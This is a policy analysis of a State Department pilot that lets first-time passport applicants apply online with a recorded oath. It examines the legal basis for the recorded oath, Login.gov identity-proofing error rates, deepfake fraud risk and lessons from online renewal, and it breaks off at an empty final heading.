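Section 213 doesn't mention appearing in person, but federal regulations require it. Under *Execution of passport application* in the eCFR, the government's online edition of those regulations, a first-time applicant must apply "by appearing in person before a passport agent or passport acceptance agent". Passport agents work for the Department, while acceptance agents are the clerks and librarians at acceptance facilities. The applicant must take the oath before one of them.

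The same regulation covers adults who have had a passport but can't use a DS-82. The statute doesn't require an oath from them, so the Department could let them apply by video just by changing its own rules.

| Adult in the pilot | Does the statute require an oath before an authorised person? | Do the regulations require appearance in person? | Can an official make an exception? |
|---|---|---|---|
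| Naturalised citizen who has never had a passport | Yes | Yes | No |
| Person whose only passport dates from before they turned 16 | No | Yes | No |
| Person whose last passport is more than 15 years old | No | Yes | Yes, by accepting an application by mail |

The State Department's regulations let a senior passport officer excuse a child from appearing in person, and excuse the parents from appearing and taking the oath. The pilot excludes children, the group for whom officials have the clearest power to waive a personal appearance.

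### What authority does the pilot rely on?

Under the pilot, a "passport agent" reviews the declaration after the applicant records it. If Sanchez is using that term as the regulations do, the reviewer has the power to take passport oaths. But Sanchez's account of Public Notice 13173 doesn't identify the authority the Department cites or mention any waiver of the rule requiring personal appearance.

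The Department probably relies at least partly on section 211a of title 22, which lets the Secretary issue passports under rules that the President sets. A 1966 executive order delegated the power to set those rules to the Secretary. The Department cited both in August 2026 when it proposed to expand online renewal. They give the Secretary wide power to write passport rules, but those rules can't override the oath that Congress requires in section 213.

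The Department could also point to the State Department authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, which told it to open the online service to adults seeking a first passport. That is a good argument for an online form but a weaker one for a recorded oath, because the same act amended section 213 and left the oath in place. According to the U.S. Code, Congress added only two sentences to the section, about an optional privacy consent form for use if a foreign government wrongfully detains the applicant. Courts generally try to give effect to both laws in such cases, and the Department could comply with both by taking applications online and hearing the oath on a live video call.

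### Is a recording "before" anyone?

The Department's best argument on the statute is that Congress let the Secretary choose who administers the oath. The eCFR's *Passport agents and passport acceptance agents* allows the Assistant Secretary for Consular Affairs to designate employees and contractors to administer it. Under the regulations, acceptance agents must certify that the applicant personally appeared, but the Department's own staff don't have to, which may be one reason to have staff review the videos.

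The Department could add that the reviewer sees and hears the applicant swear, and can replay the recording if anything looks odd. If the oath is meant to impress on people that lying is a crime, and to link a statement to the face of the person making it, a recording achieves much of that. It is also better evidence than a clerk's signature and seal.

The power to choose an official does not obviously include the power to let applicants swear without one. Nobody administers Reyes's oath. He recites it to a camera, perhaps days before the Department assigns anyone to watch the recording. In ordinary usage, swearing "before" someone means that the person is there to hear it, or at least on a live link. Someone watching a recording can reject the application later, but can't stop Reyes and ask whether he understands what he is swearing to.

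This second reading fits the words of the statute better. The Department also can't count on courts to defer to its reading. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court told judges to decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means.

### Does a declaration under penalty of perjury count as an oath?

Section 1746 of title 28, which Congress passed in 1976, lets people replace many sworn documents with a written declaration that they sign and date under penalty of perjury. If it covers first-passport applications, the Department doesn't need to show that anyone heard Reyes swear. But the section has exceptions, including any oath "required to be taken before a specified official other than a notary public".

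Whether that exception applies is a fairly close question. The Department could argue that section 213 doesn't specify an official, since postal workers, court clerks and contractors can all administer the oath. An opponent could reply that Congress specified a class of officials in 1968, when it limited that role to people the Secretary has authorised. Before then, an ordinary notary could have qualified. That change makes the opponent's argument somewhat stronger.

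A video also doesn't meet section 1746 by itself, because the declaration must be written and signed. The online form could meet that requirement if applicants sign it electronically. But if a signed declaration were enough, the video wouldn't be legally necessary. The Department may want it as extra evidence of identity, or it may doubt that section 1746 covers a first passport.

The Department accepts affirmations under penalty of perjury at hearings where people contest the loss or denial of a passport. This is a limited precedent, because witnesses at those hearings normally testify live to a hearing officer.

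### How other remote oaths work

Most US states now let notaries work by video. The signer and the notary typically see and hear each other live, the notary checks the signer's identity, and the notary or a service provider keeps a recording. State laws often treat the live call as a personal appearance, and the recording only documents that call.

Federal courts also accept oaths at a distance. Under Rule 4.1 of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure, a magistrate judge can consider a warrant application by telephone or other reliable electronic means. The judge must place the applicant under oath and may question them. Lawyers can also take depositions remotely in civil cases, with the witness answering live.

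Employment checks are a useful comparison, although they involve signed statements rather than an oath before an official. Since August 2023, employers enrolled in the government's E-Verify system have been able to inspect a new employee's documents remotely. They examine copies, then hold a live video call in which the employee presents the same documents. The Department of Homeland Security proposed a rule allowing such alternatives, took comments and amended its regulations before setting out the procedure in a notice. The amended regulations specifically allow for pilots.

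These examples support remote oaths in general, but they offer little support for a recorded oath, because in each of them someone can interrupt and ask a question.

A live oath needn't take much more staff time than a recorded one. If each oath took three minutes, a million applicants a year would require 50,000 staff hours, or about 28 full-time employees working 1,800 hours each. Missed calls and quiet periods would raise that number, and some applicants would have to wait for a call. But staff already have to watch the recordings, so much of this time isn't extra.

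### Can a notice set aside a regulation?

Even if a court accepted the recorded oath under the statute, the Department would still have to explain why applicants don't need to appear in person. Agencies generally have to follow their own regulations until they amend them. The version of the rule on the eCFR in mid-August had no exception for pilots, and Sanchez describes a notice but no amendment.

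The State Department's statements make this harder to defend. In August it wrote that certain limits on online renewal "cannot be removed by any action other than rulemaking". Those limits are in the same section of the regulations as the requirement to appear in person. It also wrote that it would need another rule to let people renew online with passports issued more than 15 years ago. Less than three months later, it planned to let people with passports that old apply online under the pilot, though with a different form.

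The Department could point out that the pilot is voluntary and temporary, and that it removes a burden from applicants. It could also point out that the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how agencies make rules, exempts some procedural rules and foreign affairs matters from public comment. An exemption would let the Department amend the regulation faster, but the Department would still have to follow the regulation until then.

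A better reply comes from *American Farm Lines v. Black Ball Freight Service* (1970), in which the Supreme Court allowed an agency to relax a procedural rule adopted mainly for its own convenience. But that decision was about relaxing a rule in a particular case, whereas the pilot sets one aside for whole groups of people for a year. The requirement to appear also not only keeps the Department's work orderly but helps establish identity, which protects people whose names an impostor might use.

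The execution fee raises a smaller problem. The State Department's regulations impose it "when the applicant is required to execute the application in person". If Reyes doesn't have to appear in person, that clause doesn't seem to cover his $35 fee, and if he does, his video doesn't comply with the rule. The Department could look for another legal basis, since the regulations also allow any other passport fee the law authorises.

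### What public comment would have added

The Department has used full rulemaking for much smaller changes. In October 2022 it proposed to let a parent who can't attend a child's application sign a consent form before a passport specialist instead of a notary. The Federal Register notice allowed 60 days for public comment, and the Department issued the final rule in July 2024, 21 months after the proposal. The Department also made online renewal possible by amending its regulations in 2021.

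The Department has started a programme without a rule before. It set up its programme for passport couriers, companies that deliver applications by hand, as a matter of policy, and was still taking comments last year on regulations to continue it (State Department, 2025). It may also see the recorded oath as something to try first and put into a rule later. The difference is that the passport regulations flatly require pilot applicants to appear in person.

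When the Department proposes a rule, it has to consider the comments and answer the significant ones, and a court can strike down the rule if the answers are poor. Other notices can require much less. For example, when the Department asked in April 2026 about dropping the 50-page passport book, it wrote in the Federal Register that it did not plan to respond to comments there. In a rulemaking on the pilot, the Department would probably have had to explain why it chose a recording over a live call, the choice that creates most of the legal risk under the statute.

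### What would happen if the oath were invalid?

Reyes probably wouldn't lose his passport. The State Department's regulations list the events that make a passport invalid, such as revocation, a reported theft or serious damage, and a defective oath isn't among them. The Department may revoke a passport obtained "illegally, fraudulently or erroneously", but it doesn't have to, and the holder would have 60 days to request a hearing. The Department would have little reason to punish people for following its instructions, and it could ask them to swear again.

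An invalid oath could matter more if Reyes had lied. The federal perjury statute covers false statements made under oath before a competent officer or in a declaration that section 1746 permits, so a defence lawyer could argue that it doesn't cover the recording. Reyes could still be prosecuted under a separate law against false statements in passport applications, which doesn't depend on an oath.

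It's not clear who would sue. Successful applicants have no reason to complain, and someone who merely dislikes the policy usually can't bring a case. A county clerk's office might have a better claim, because it keeps the execution fees it collects, which come to $175,000 a year for an office that handles 5,000 applications. But the pilot may be too small for any one office to show that it has lost money.

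### What a permanent programme would need

To make the service permanent, the Department should at least amend the rule on personal appearance and the clause on the execution fee. It would also have to comply with the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires approval from the White House budget office for forms like the DS-11. The State Department's *60-Day Notice of Proposed Information Collection* invited comments on the paper form before the Department submitted it for approval, and another 30 days of comment followed. A permanent online version with a video would probably need similar approval.

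New regulations would be enough for people who have already had a passport. The rules for first-time applicants are harder to change because the Department can't amend section 213. It could switch to a live oath, which would probably satisfy the statute, or ask Congress to accept a declaration under penalty of perjury. Keeping the recorded oath without a new law would put the whole service at risk, depending on how a court interprets the word "before".

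The pilot ends on 20 November 2027. To have a permanent rule in place by then at the pace of the parental consent rule, the Department would have had to propose it in February 2026, nine months before the pilot was due to open. It will have to move much faster, extend the pilot or let the service lapse.

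## How well can identity and citizenship be checked without a meeting?

The State Department has first-time applicants appear in person mainly to establish who they are, so the pilot depends heavily on how well Login.gov can do that remotely. In recent government tests, the best software was very good at comparing faces and fairly good at detecting fake ones, but most products were bad at detecting forged ID cards. Citizenship needs a separate check, which is probably easier for the naturalised citizens in the pilot's first phase than for most people born in the United States.

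### What Login.gov checks

Danilo Reyes, the hypothetical new citizen from Toledo, first photographs his Ohio driver's licence, because Login.gov doesn't accept scans. According to Login.gov's *Identity Verification Overview*, software reads his details off the card and checks whether its layout and security features look genuine. Login.gov also compares the data with the issuer's records. A forger can copy the look of an Ohio licence but can't easily add an invented person to Ohio's database, though the comparison helps less when the forged card carries a real person's details.

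Reyes then takes a selfie, which software compares with the photo on his licence. GSA (2024) stresses that this is a one-to-one match, so the software doesn't search a collection of faces for people who look like him. According to its help page *What Is IAL2?*, Login.gov also analyses the selfie for signs that it comes from a living person who is present. Liveness checks like this can be active, where the user has to do something such as turn their head, or passive, where software only analyses the image.

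The applicant then enters his Social Security number and address. Login.gov checks that his name, date of birth and Social Security number belong to one person, according to its flow chart, *Login.gov identity verification with biometric flow* (2024). Government Executive's *Login.gov to add passports as identity proofing option* reports that the government often uses credit bureaus for such checks, even though it already holds much of the data it would need.

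Sanchez doesn't mention a phone check in the pilot, but Login.gov's strictest service requires one. Reyes needs a US phone number linked in records to his name, date of birth and Social Security number, and he has to enter a code that Login.gov sends to that number.

Agencies can require every user to complete the face match, or they can let people whom Login.gov verified earlier without a selfie skip it. The pilot's liveness check suggests that the Department requires the match for everyone, which is safer for passports, but Sanchez's account doesn't confirm this.

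### The federal standard

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the government's rules for identity proofing. It issued the current version, SP 800-63-4, in 2025. The volume on proofing, *Digital Identity Guidelines* by Temoshok, Abruzzi and colleagues, has three identity assurance levels:

- IAL1 gives some assurance that the identity exists and that the applicant is its owner.
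- IAL2 requires stronger evidence and a more careful check that it belongs to the applicant, often through a face match.
- IAL3 also requires a trained agent to deal with the applicant in an attended session on site, and to collect a biometric such as a face image.

Login.gov's enhanced service is certified at IAL2, a federal standard for identity checks. In 2023, GSA's watchdog criticised Login.gov for misleading agencies about the standard it met. Login.gov then added face matching, and the Kantara Initiative, an independent assessor, certified the service in 2024.

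That certification used Revision 3 of the standard, and NIST published Revision 4 in 2025. It requires a check of death records and recommends checking whether someone has recently moved the applicant's phone number to a new device. A draft of Revision 4 also cut the permitted rate of false face matches from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric authentication accuracy bar rises, assurance levels evolve in NIST guidance*. iProov (2025), a company that sells face checks, writes that remote services at IAL2 must now analyse images for signs of AI generation. Login.gov may already do all of this, but its 2024 certification isn't evidence that it does.

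Login.gov also linked to State Department passport records in 2025, starting with passport books. GSA called the link the first partnership of its kind between federal agencies.

It is less clear whether applicants can use a passport card as ID. Sanchez says the pilot accepts them, but Login.gov's *Accepted Identity Documents* lists them among the documents Login.gov refuses. GSA had planned to add cards by the end of 2025, so the help page may be out of date. Anyone whose only ID is a passport card may want to confirm that it is accepted before applying.

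The link between passports and Login.gov makes a wrongly issued passport more harmful. If an impostor gets one through the pilot, the State Department's records will show it as valid, and the impostor may be able to use it to pass Login.gov's checks for other services.

### Two kinds of error

A system's false rejection rate is the share of genuine users it turns away. Its false acceptance rate is the share of fraudulent attempts, involving either an impostor or a fake, that it lets through.

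Suppose 100,000 people apply, of whom 100 are impostors, and the system wrongly rejects 10% of genuine applicants and wrongly accepts 5% of impostors. It will turn away 9,990 of the 99,900 genuine applicants and 95 of the impostors, and let the other five impostors through. More than 99% of the people it turns away will be genuine. A failed check is therefore weak evidence of fraud, and genuine applicants who fail it need another way to apply.

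Adding more checks affects genuine users and impostors differently. Reyes has to pass all of them. If the document, selfie and liveness checks each wrongly reject 5% of genuine users, and their errors are independent, about 14% of genuine users will fail at least one ($1 - 0.95^3 \approx 0.14$). An impostor may not have to fool all three. If someone forges a licence with their own photograph, their live face will match the card, so the selfie and liveness checks offer little protection and the document and record checks have to catch the forgery.

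### What the tests found

*A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports a test of five commercial products that combine document, selfie and liveness checks. GSA recruited the 3,991 participants between August 2023 and April 2024. They used their own phones to photograph their ID and take a selfie for each product. The researchers measured only false rejections.

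The best product wrongly rejected 10.5% of participants. Three others rejected between 14.3% and 15.8%, and the worst rejected 53.1%. One of the middle three rejected 15.8% of participants overall, but rejected Black participants and people with darker skin significantly more often. Another rejected Asian American and Pacific Islander participants significantly less often than average.

The other products didn't show significant differences between groups, but this is only moderately reassuring because a fairly large gap could go undetected. One of them had an average rejection rate of 14.3%, and a group's rate could fall anywhere from 6.4% to 22.2% without counting as unequal.

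These figures probably overstate how many people would ultimately fail, because participants weren't told whether they had passed and so couldn't correct a bad photo. Login.gov allows five failures before making users wait six hours. But Fatima and colleagues also left out people who abandoned the study midway, some for technical reasons. None of the five rates can be treated as Login.gov's, because the study didn't name the products and, according to Biometric Update's *Login.gov certified for IAL2 by Kantara with selfie biometrics addition*, Login.gov had not named its face-matching supplier when it was certified.

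The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) ran newer tests in its 2025 Remote Identity Validation Rally and published the results in 2026. It tested each part of the identity check separately, with a minimum standard and a stricter goal for each. The table shows how many products met at least the minimum.

| Check | Products tested | Met the minimum for false rejection | Met the minimum for false acceptance |
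|---|---|---|---|
| Matching a selfie to an ID photo | 16 | At least 10 | At least 10, but only 7 had acceptable rates against demographically similar impostors |
| Liveness | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| Detecting forged ID documents | 7 | 3 | 2 |

Face matching did best. DHS tested it with 1,632 volunteers, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Five of the 16 products met every goal, but three others failed to match genuine users more than half the time. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that impostors from the same demographic group as the victim were harder to catch, with an error rate 11 times higher on the median product. This matters for passports because a sensible impostor would choose a victim they resemble. Shufti, one of the leading vendors, still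 reported only 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons, or 1 in 5,000.

Liveness checks varied much more. The best passive product accepted 1.7% of attacks and rejected under 0.5% of genuine users, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*. One active product stopped every attack but rejected about 6% of genuine users. Most of the others did not meet the minimum security requirement.

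The document checks did even worse, with only one of the seven products meeting the minimum on every measure. DHS tested them with ID cards from Maryland and California and with fraudulent documents that its investigators helped supply. One product rejected only 0.6% of genuine cards but accepted 13.8% of the fakes. Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that another rejected over 97% of genuine cards and still accepted more than 10% of the fakes.

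Login.gov shouldn't rely on how a licence looks. Its comparison of the licence with the issuer's records is probably the more valuable part of the document check, but it's hard to say how much that comparison adds without testing the full service against forged and stolen identities.

### Who is likely to fail?

According to GSA, 94% of US adults have a driver's licence or a passport. First-time applicants have no passport, so more than 6% of them may have trouble. Login.gov also does not accept expired or temporary IDs, military IDs, tribal IDs or green cards.

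People with a suitable card can still fail the record checks. Software may misread a name, or an address may be out of date. Login.gov's *Verify my information* page suggests that people who have moved recently try a previous address. Credit bureaus may have little data on people with short financial histories. This could be a particular problem for recent immigrants, whom the first phase is meant to serve. Someone whose phone is on a relative's plan may also fail, because the number might not be linked to their name.

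Error rates also varied significantly between smartphones in an earlier round of DHS tests, according to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*.

Login.gov's fallback is a visit to one of about 18,000 participating post offices. The user still has to start online by entering their details and passing the record and phone checks. They then get a barcode valid for seven days. A postal clerk scans it, examines the ID for tampering and compares the photo with the user's face. Login.gov emails the result within 24 hours.

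Verifying his identity at a post office should help Reyes if his camera takes blurry pictures, but not if the records are wrong or his phone number doesn't match. Sanchez doesn't say whether the pilot accepts people who verify this way. Even if it does, an applicant who has to go to a post office loses much of the convenience of applying online.

The paper DS-11 is the more complete fallback, since it requires neither a credit history nor a phone in the applicant's name. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DOS proposes changes to the Affidavit of Identifying Witness form* describes a Department form on which a witness can swear to an applicant's identity when the applicant's own evidence isn't enough. Someone wrongly rejected online should therefore usually still be able to get a passport, though it would take more time and a trip.

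### Checking citizenship separately

Login.gov "does not verify U.S. citizenship", according to its guidance to agencies. Even if Reyes passes its checks, the State Department has to check citizenship some other way.

USCIS should have a record of Reyes's naturalisation under his registration number. Its online service, SAVE, lets other agencies confirm whether someone has naturalised. USCIS also photographs and fingerprints applicants for citizenship, and the naturalisation certificate carries a photograph. If the State Department compared Reyes's selfie with a photo from USCIS, it could establish that the person at the camera is the person who naturalised. It's unclear whether the pilot does this.

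Birth certificates are harder to check. In 2000 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services counted more than 6,400 issuing offices and over 14,000 versions of the certificate, and few people could recognise every old county form. A reviewer looking at a photograph also can't feel a raised seal.

Electronic records can do part of the checking. Approved agencies can check a birth record through a system shared by state vital-records offices. Since 2025, SAVE has also been able to look up US-born citizens through Social Security data, although the Social Security Administration didn't require proof of citizenship from all applicants until the late 1970s. But a birth record has no photograph to tie it to the adult applying, so an impostor with someone else's genuine certificate would pass the check.

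The Department doesn't appear to have given this as its reason for starting with naturalised citizens, and it wouldn't fully explain the order of the phases. USCIS also issues Certificates of Citizenship, and the State Department itself issues Consular Reports of Birth Abroad, yet people with either document must wait for a later phase. The Department may have wanted a small first group, or its connection to USCIS may cover only some records.

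Former passport holders are probably the easiest group to check, because the Department already has their records and should have an old photograph. The main difficulty is the photograph's age, since someone who last had a passport at 12 may look very different at 30.

### The counter also let fraud through

The pilot should be compared with in-person checks as they work in practice, and those have missed fraud. GAO sent an undercover investigator to apply for passports with counterfeit or fraudulently obtained documents, and reported in March 2009 that all four attempts had succeeded. In one, the investigator used the Social Security number of a man who had died in 1965, and in another, the investigator, who was 53, used the number of a fictitious five-year-old.

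GAO tried again in 2010 with seven fraudulent applications. The Department caught two and issued passports for the other five, though it recovered two of those from the mail. Across both rounds, it issued passports for nine of the 11 fraudulent applications.

Clerks accepted forged documents in person, and passport specialists then missed warning signs in the data. Login.gov's record checks would probably have stopped the two applications with the odd Social Security numbers, because the dates of birth wouldn't have matched. But the State Department now checks paper applications against Social Security records too, so that process should also work better today. Eleven attempts by skilled investigators are far too few to estimate how often ordinary fraud succeeds.

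People are not especially good at matching strangers' faces either. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White et al., 2014) tested Australian passport officers on comparing live people with photographs. The officers wrongly accepted 14% of the photos that showed someone else, and they did no better than students on a similar task. The best software in the DHS tests had far lower error rates. Those tests used different faces and conditions, so the exact gap isn't meaningful, but replacing a clerk's visual check with good software could well make face matching more accurate.

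### AI-generated faces and documents

In a remote check, an applicant can submit an image or video of someone who isn't there, a problem that checking people at a counter largely avoids. Diel and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined results from 56 papers and found that people correctly told real from fake only about 56% of the time, compared with roughly 50% for guessing. Image and video generators have improved a lot since then, so an unaided reviewer today would probably do no better.

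Criminals already use such fakes against remote identity checks. In November 2024 the Treasury Department's financial crimes unit warned banks about a rise in reports of suspected deepfakes, particularly fake identity documents that customers had used to get past identity checks. The warning didn't estimate how many attempts succeeded, and opening a bank account isn't the same as getting a passport.

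The DHS liveness results only partly address this threat. Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase* reports that DHS described the attacks in terms of photographs, displays, masks and "other techniques". A product that detects a mask in front of the camera may not detect a fake video that bypasses the camera. These are different kinds of attack, and iProov argues that very few products can detect the second. iProov sells a product for that purpose, so its claim needs independent testing.

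The number of fraudulent attempts could matter as much as their success rate. Someone who takes a forged licence to a post office has to spend time there and risks arrest. Online, the same person could apply from another country and use software to help prepare many applications. Suppose a counter lets through 20% of 50 fraudulent applications, while an online system lets through only 2% of 1,000. The online system would issue 20 bad passports and the counter ten, even though the online system misses a much smaller share of the fraud.

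Several things should limit the number of attempts by impostors. Login.gov allows one verified account per person across its IAL2 services, each passport application costs $165, and the Department has to mail the passport to an address. An impostor who wants to travel also needs a passport photo that looks like them. If a person or software compares that photo with the licence, the selfie and the video, the Department has a good chance of noticing a mismatch.

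### What an agent sees and what a reviewer sees

A counter agent can hold the licence, tilt it to look at the security features and feel whether it is the right thickness. The agent also sees the applicant in person, where a deepfake is no use, and can ask an unexpected question if something seems wrong. But the agent may be a librarian or postal clerk who does this alongside other work, has only a few minutes, and can't look up the applicant's earlier records.

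Someone reviewing Reyes's recording can't do any of this, but they can enlarge the images, run detection software and pass a doubtful case to a fraud specialist without Reyes standing there. They may also be able to see official records that a clerk can't.

The most important advantage is probably being able to compare the applicant with a photo the government already holds. If the reviewer has only a licence image, a selfie and a video, everything came from the applicant's own devices, and a good set of fakes could match perfectly. An old passport photo or a photo from USCIS would be much harder to fake, because the government obtained it before the application began. The Department could make the pilot considerably safer by requiring this comparison in every case, which should be possible for most people in the first phase.

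The fairest way to compare the two systems would be to repeat GAO's undercover tests at counters and in the pilot at the same time, using similar false identities. Neither GAO nor the Department appears to have published such a test.

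## What happened when renewals went online, and what would change at full scale?

Online passport renewal is the closest precedent for the pilot, although renewals are easier because the State Department has already verified the applicants once. The Department's first attempt, in 2022 and 2023, pleased applicants but slowed staff so badly that it shut the system down. The second version opened to the public in 2024 and now handles more than half of renewals. Moving first passports online on a similar scale would take fees away from post offices, libraries and clerks, and shift much of their passport work to the Department.

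### Years of delay

The Department began modernising its consular computer systems in 2009, and online renewal became part of that programme. In 2016 it postponed online renewal for two years to concentrate on an expected surge in applications. When the Department's inspector general later reviewed the project, it had cost more than $18 million and was due in December 2021. FedScoop reported that the inspectors found "virtually no progress" over a decade on online renewal and another passport system. They blamed this on the passport office's dependence on a separate technology office.

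The wider programme had similar problems. The State Department OIG's *Audit of the Management and Administration of the Consular Systems Modernization Program* (2023) criticised weak oversight and unqualified project managers, and questioned $14.3 million in costs that lacked supporting records. The Department also had to restart a major procurement, which delayed the programme by about 58 months. But the programme was meant to replace or combine more than 90 systems, so the questioned costs and the delay can't be attributed to online renewal alone.

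The regulation took much less time. The State Department proposed it in August 2021, received twelve relevant comments, none of them opposed, and issued the final rule that December. The department predicted that the online form would take five minutes instead of 40 and that applicants would save up to three weeks of mailing and initial handling.

One commenter asked the Department to include first-time applicants in online renewal. The Department refused, writing that the statute requires first-time applicants to verify their applications by "an in person oath" and that online renewal couldn't meet that requirement. If someone challenged the pilot's recorded oath in court, the Department would have to explain why it now reads the same statute differently.

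### Why the first trial closed

The trial opened to federal employees and contractors in February 2022 and to the public that August, in rounds of up to 25,000 people. By September almost 45,000 people had renewed online, according to the Partnership for Public Service's *Bureau of Consular Affairs, Department of State*. Of those who applied, 93% said the process was easy. The main complaint was about uploading photos, so the Department rewrote its instructions and improved the upload tool. It also learned that many people renewed in the evening or on weekends, when its help line was closed.

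Problems arose when application volume increased. BAL's *United States State Department closes pilot program for online passport renewals* (2023) reports that more than 500,000 people had applied by February 2023, which implies a monthly rate roughly 20 times higher than in the early rounds. GAO dates the main rollout to December 2022 and reports that the Department had not adequately stress-tested the system.

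Passport specialists found the system slow and hard to navigate. Officials told GAO that someone who normally adjudicated 200 applications a day could manage only eight online. Some specialists instead printed the applications, adjudicated them on paper and scanned them back in. A former employee told Government Executive that applications also got lost because of how the system organised work queues.

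From early February to mid-April 2023, managers assigned 30% to 44% of staff to online renewals. If all of them had worked at eight applications a day, the Department's total output would have fallen by 29% to 42%. The actual loss was probably smaller. The Department had 1,212 specialists at the start of that fiscal year, and even 44% of them, working at that rate for ten weeks, would have cleared only about 210,000 applications. Either the rate fell to eight a day only in the worst periods, or staff cleared much of the rest through printing and other workarounds.

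The Department stopped accepting new accounts for the trial on 7 February and paused the service on 8 March. It said it wanted to "introduce improvements based on customer feedback", according to Afar's *You Used to Be Able to Renew Your Passport Online*. That explanation leaves out the problems its own staff were having. In May, nearly 200 House members asked the Department about passport delays and its plans for online renewal (Government Executive, 2023).

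The online renewal trial made the 2023 backlog worse but wasn't its main cause. GAO also blames a shortage of specialists and nearly two million more applications than the Department had expected. The trial's early satisfaction scores didn't reflect these problems because applicants saw only the form. For the same reason, good scores in the DS-11 pilot wouldn't show whether specialists can keep up with applications.

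### What the Department rebuilt

Government Executive's *How State finally got online passport renewal to stick* (2026) gives the fullest account of how the Department fixed online renewal. For the first version, the Department gave technologists a list of requirements without consulting the people who adjudicate applications. For the second, the team tested the system with frontline staff and replaced only the part that applicants see, so specialists kept largely the same system they already used for other applications.

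The Department reopened the service in June 2024 with a limit on daily applications. Fortune (2024) reported that the Department expected this test to last "several months". The Department opened the service fully on 18 September. Matt Pierce, a senior official in the Bureau of Consular Affairs, said in Federal News Network's *Passport demand is ‘magnitudes’ higher, but State Dept isn’t seeing backlogs* (2025) that developers could make small changes quickly instead of waiting six months for a new release.

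### Results since 2024

At launch, the Department estimated that up to 5 million people a year could use the service, compared with 9.6 million renewals the year before, according to the Minnesota Spokesman-Recorder (2024). Nearly half of renewals were online by August 2025, and over half by May 2026. By then the Department had issued more than 7.3 million passports through the system, or about 4.4 million a year since the full launch, which is close to its estimate. The online share is still below the 65% that Antony Blinken, then Secretary of State, mentioned in March 2023, according to Reason.

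Users seem to like it. Pierce said 94% gave positive feedback and 86% said the experience had increased their trust in government services. Neither news report gives the response rate or shows whether the survey included people who gave up before submitting.

The time saved is less certain. Pierce said in May that an online renewal takes 20 minutes instead of 40, and that the service had saved Americans over a million hours, but in August 2026 the State Department wrote that the time burden for online and paper renewals was "virtually identical". If each of the 7.3 million renewals did save 20 minutes, the savings would come to about 2.4 million hours, so the Department's total would be either a cautious estimate or out of date.

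Photographs may explain part of the difference. In a Department survey, 34% of online applicants had paid a post office or other professional for their photo, perhaps because they couldn't produce an acceptable one themselves. The Department found that people who needed a commercial photo saved only a little time by applying online. Pilot applicants will also have to upload a photo, so some may still make a trip to have one taken.

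Processing times have returned to normal, though online renewal isn't the only reason. The Department told Congress in June 2026 that it was meeting its target of four to six weeks for routine applications, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Department had issued a record 27.3 million passports in fiscal 2025 and had increased its adjudicative staff by more than 32% since January 2022.

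The Department doesn't appear to have published how often the online system leads it to refuse a genuine renewal or issue a passport to the wrong person. Those error rates would be more useful for judging the pilot than another satisfaction score.

### The August 2026 proposal

Online renewal is open only to people in the United States who are at least 25. Their ten-year passport must expire within a year or have expired less than five years ago. In August 2026 the Department proposed to open the service to Americans abroad, country by country, and to gradually relax the one-year limit on remaining validity. It estimated that the overseas change could add as many as 220,000 online applications in fiscal 2027. It forecast a total of 6.28 million online renewals that year, about 60% of all renewals.

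The change could be substantial for people abroad. Some now have to visit a consulate twice, and the Department assumes they lose half a day's work. The validity change would mainly help people who want to renew early, for instance before a long trip, but the Department doesn't estimate how many there are.

The Department estimates that the proposal would save $148.7 million a year, but this is a poor estimate of what the rule itself would save. About $19 million comes from applicants abroad. The rest comes from 6.06 million renewals in the United States, and most of those people could probably renew online without the rule. The Department also seems to have miscalculated the photo savings. It multiplied the $15 cost of a photo by the number of people who had paid for one instead of the number who hadn't. Correcting this would raise the photo savings from $31 million to $60 million.

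The 60-day comment period was due to end on 27 October, and the Congressional Research Service still called the rule a proposal on 2 November. The 2021 rule became final about 11 weeks after its comment period closed. At the same pace, this one would become final in January 2027.

### What carries over to first passports

The clearest lesson is that the Department should test the specialists' side of the system at high volume. The first renewal trial worked well with tens of thousands of people and broke down with hundreds of thousands. The DS-11 pilot is also starting with small groups, so a smooth first few months would be weak evidence that it could handle millions of applications. A daily limit like the one in 2024 would let the Department raise volume gradually and stop when specialists start to fall behind.

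The repair that saved online renewal will be harder to repeat for first passports. A renewal can appear on a specialist's screen much as it did before, but an online DS-11 comes with a video and the results of remote identity checks. Specialists need a way to review these, so the Department will have to change the part of the system it deliberately left alone.

There are other reasons for caution about the technology. In August the Department wrote that it lacked the technical capability to renew passports online if they were more than 15 years old, and that accepting renewals from people with lost or stolen passports would require major changes to adjudication. Yet Sanchez's account suggests that both groups can use the pilot. Treating them as new applicants may avoid the problem, since specialists can examine new evidence instead of relying on the old passport. But the Department hasn't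 explained how it solved these problems in under three months.

The State Department is also working with a different team. Luis Coronado, who helped lead the renewal project, has left. The administration closed 18F, a government digital consultancy that worked on the system, and turned the U.S. Digital Service into the home of the Department of Government Efficiency. The State Department took more than a decade to put renewals online, but it has moved faster on first applications. Pierce said in May that it planned to pilot them online "in the coming years", and it announced the pilot six months later.

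Other lessons from renewals don't carry over to people who have never had a passport. A low fraud rate among renewals would be weak evidence about the rate among first applications. It would be better evidence about the former passport holders in the pilot, whose old records the Department can consult.

The gap will be widest when the pilot reaches applicants who rely on birth certificates. Checking those online would require data-sharing agreements with thousands of localities. Nancy Pace, the Department's chief of customer service, called this "a huge undertaking," according to the Partnership for Public Service. In May 2026, Pierce still described such agreements as a future task.

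Relying on more databases also creates more ways for the system to fail. In March 2023, passport systems at the National Passport Center were down 8% of the time, which the Department estimated had reduced output by 68,000 passports. An online DS-11 would also depend on Login.gov and outside citizenship records.

Demand for first passports is also harder to predict than demand for renewals. The Department knows when existing passports expire, but about half of Americans have no passport and could apply at any time. An easier process might persuade many of them to apply. Applying online may save new citizens less effort than it seems, because the Department already arranges for people to apply at some naturalisation ceremonies.

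### Who receives the $35 now

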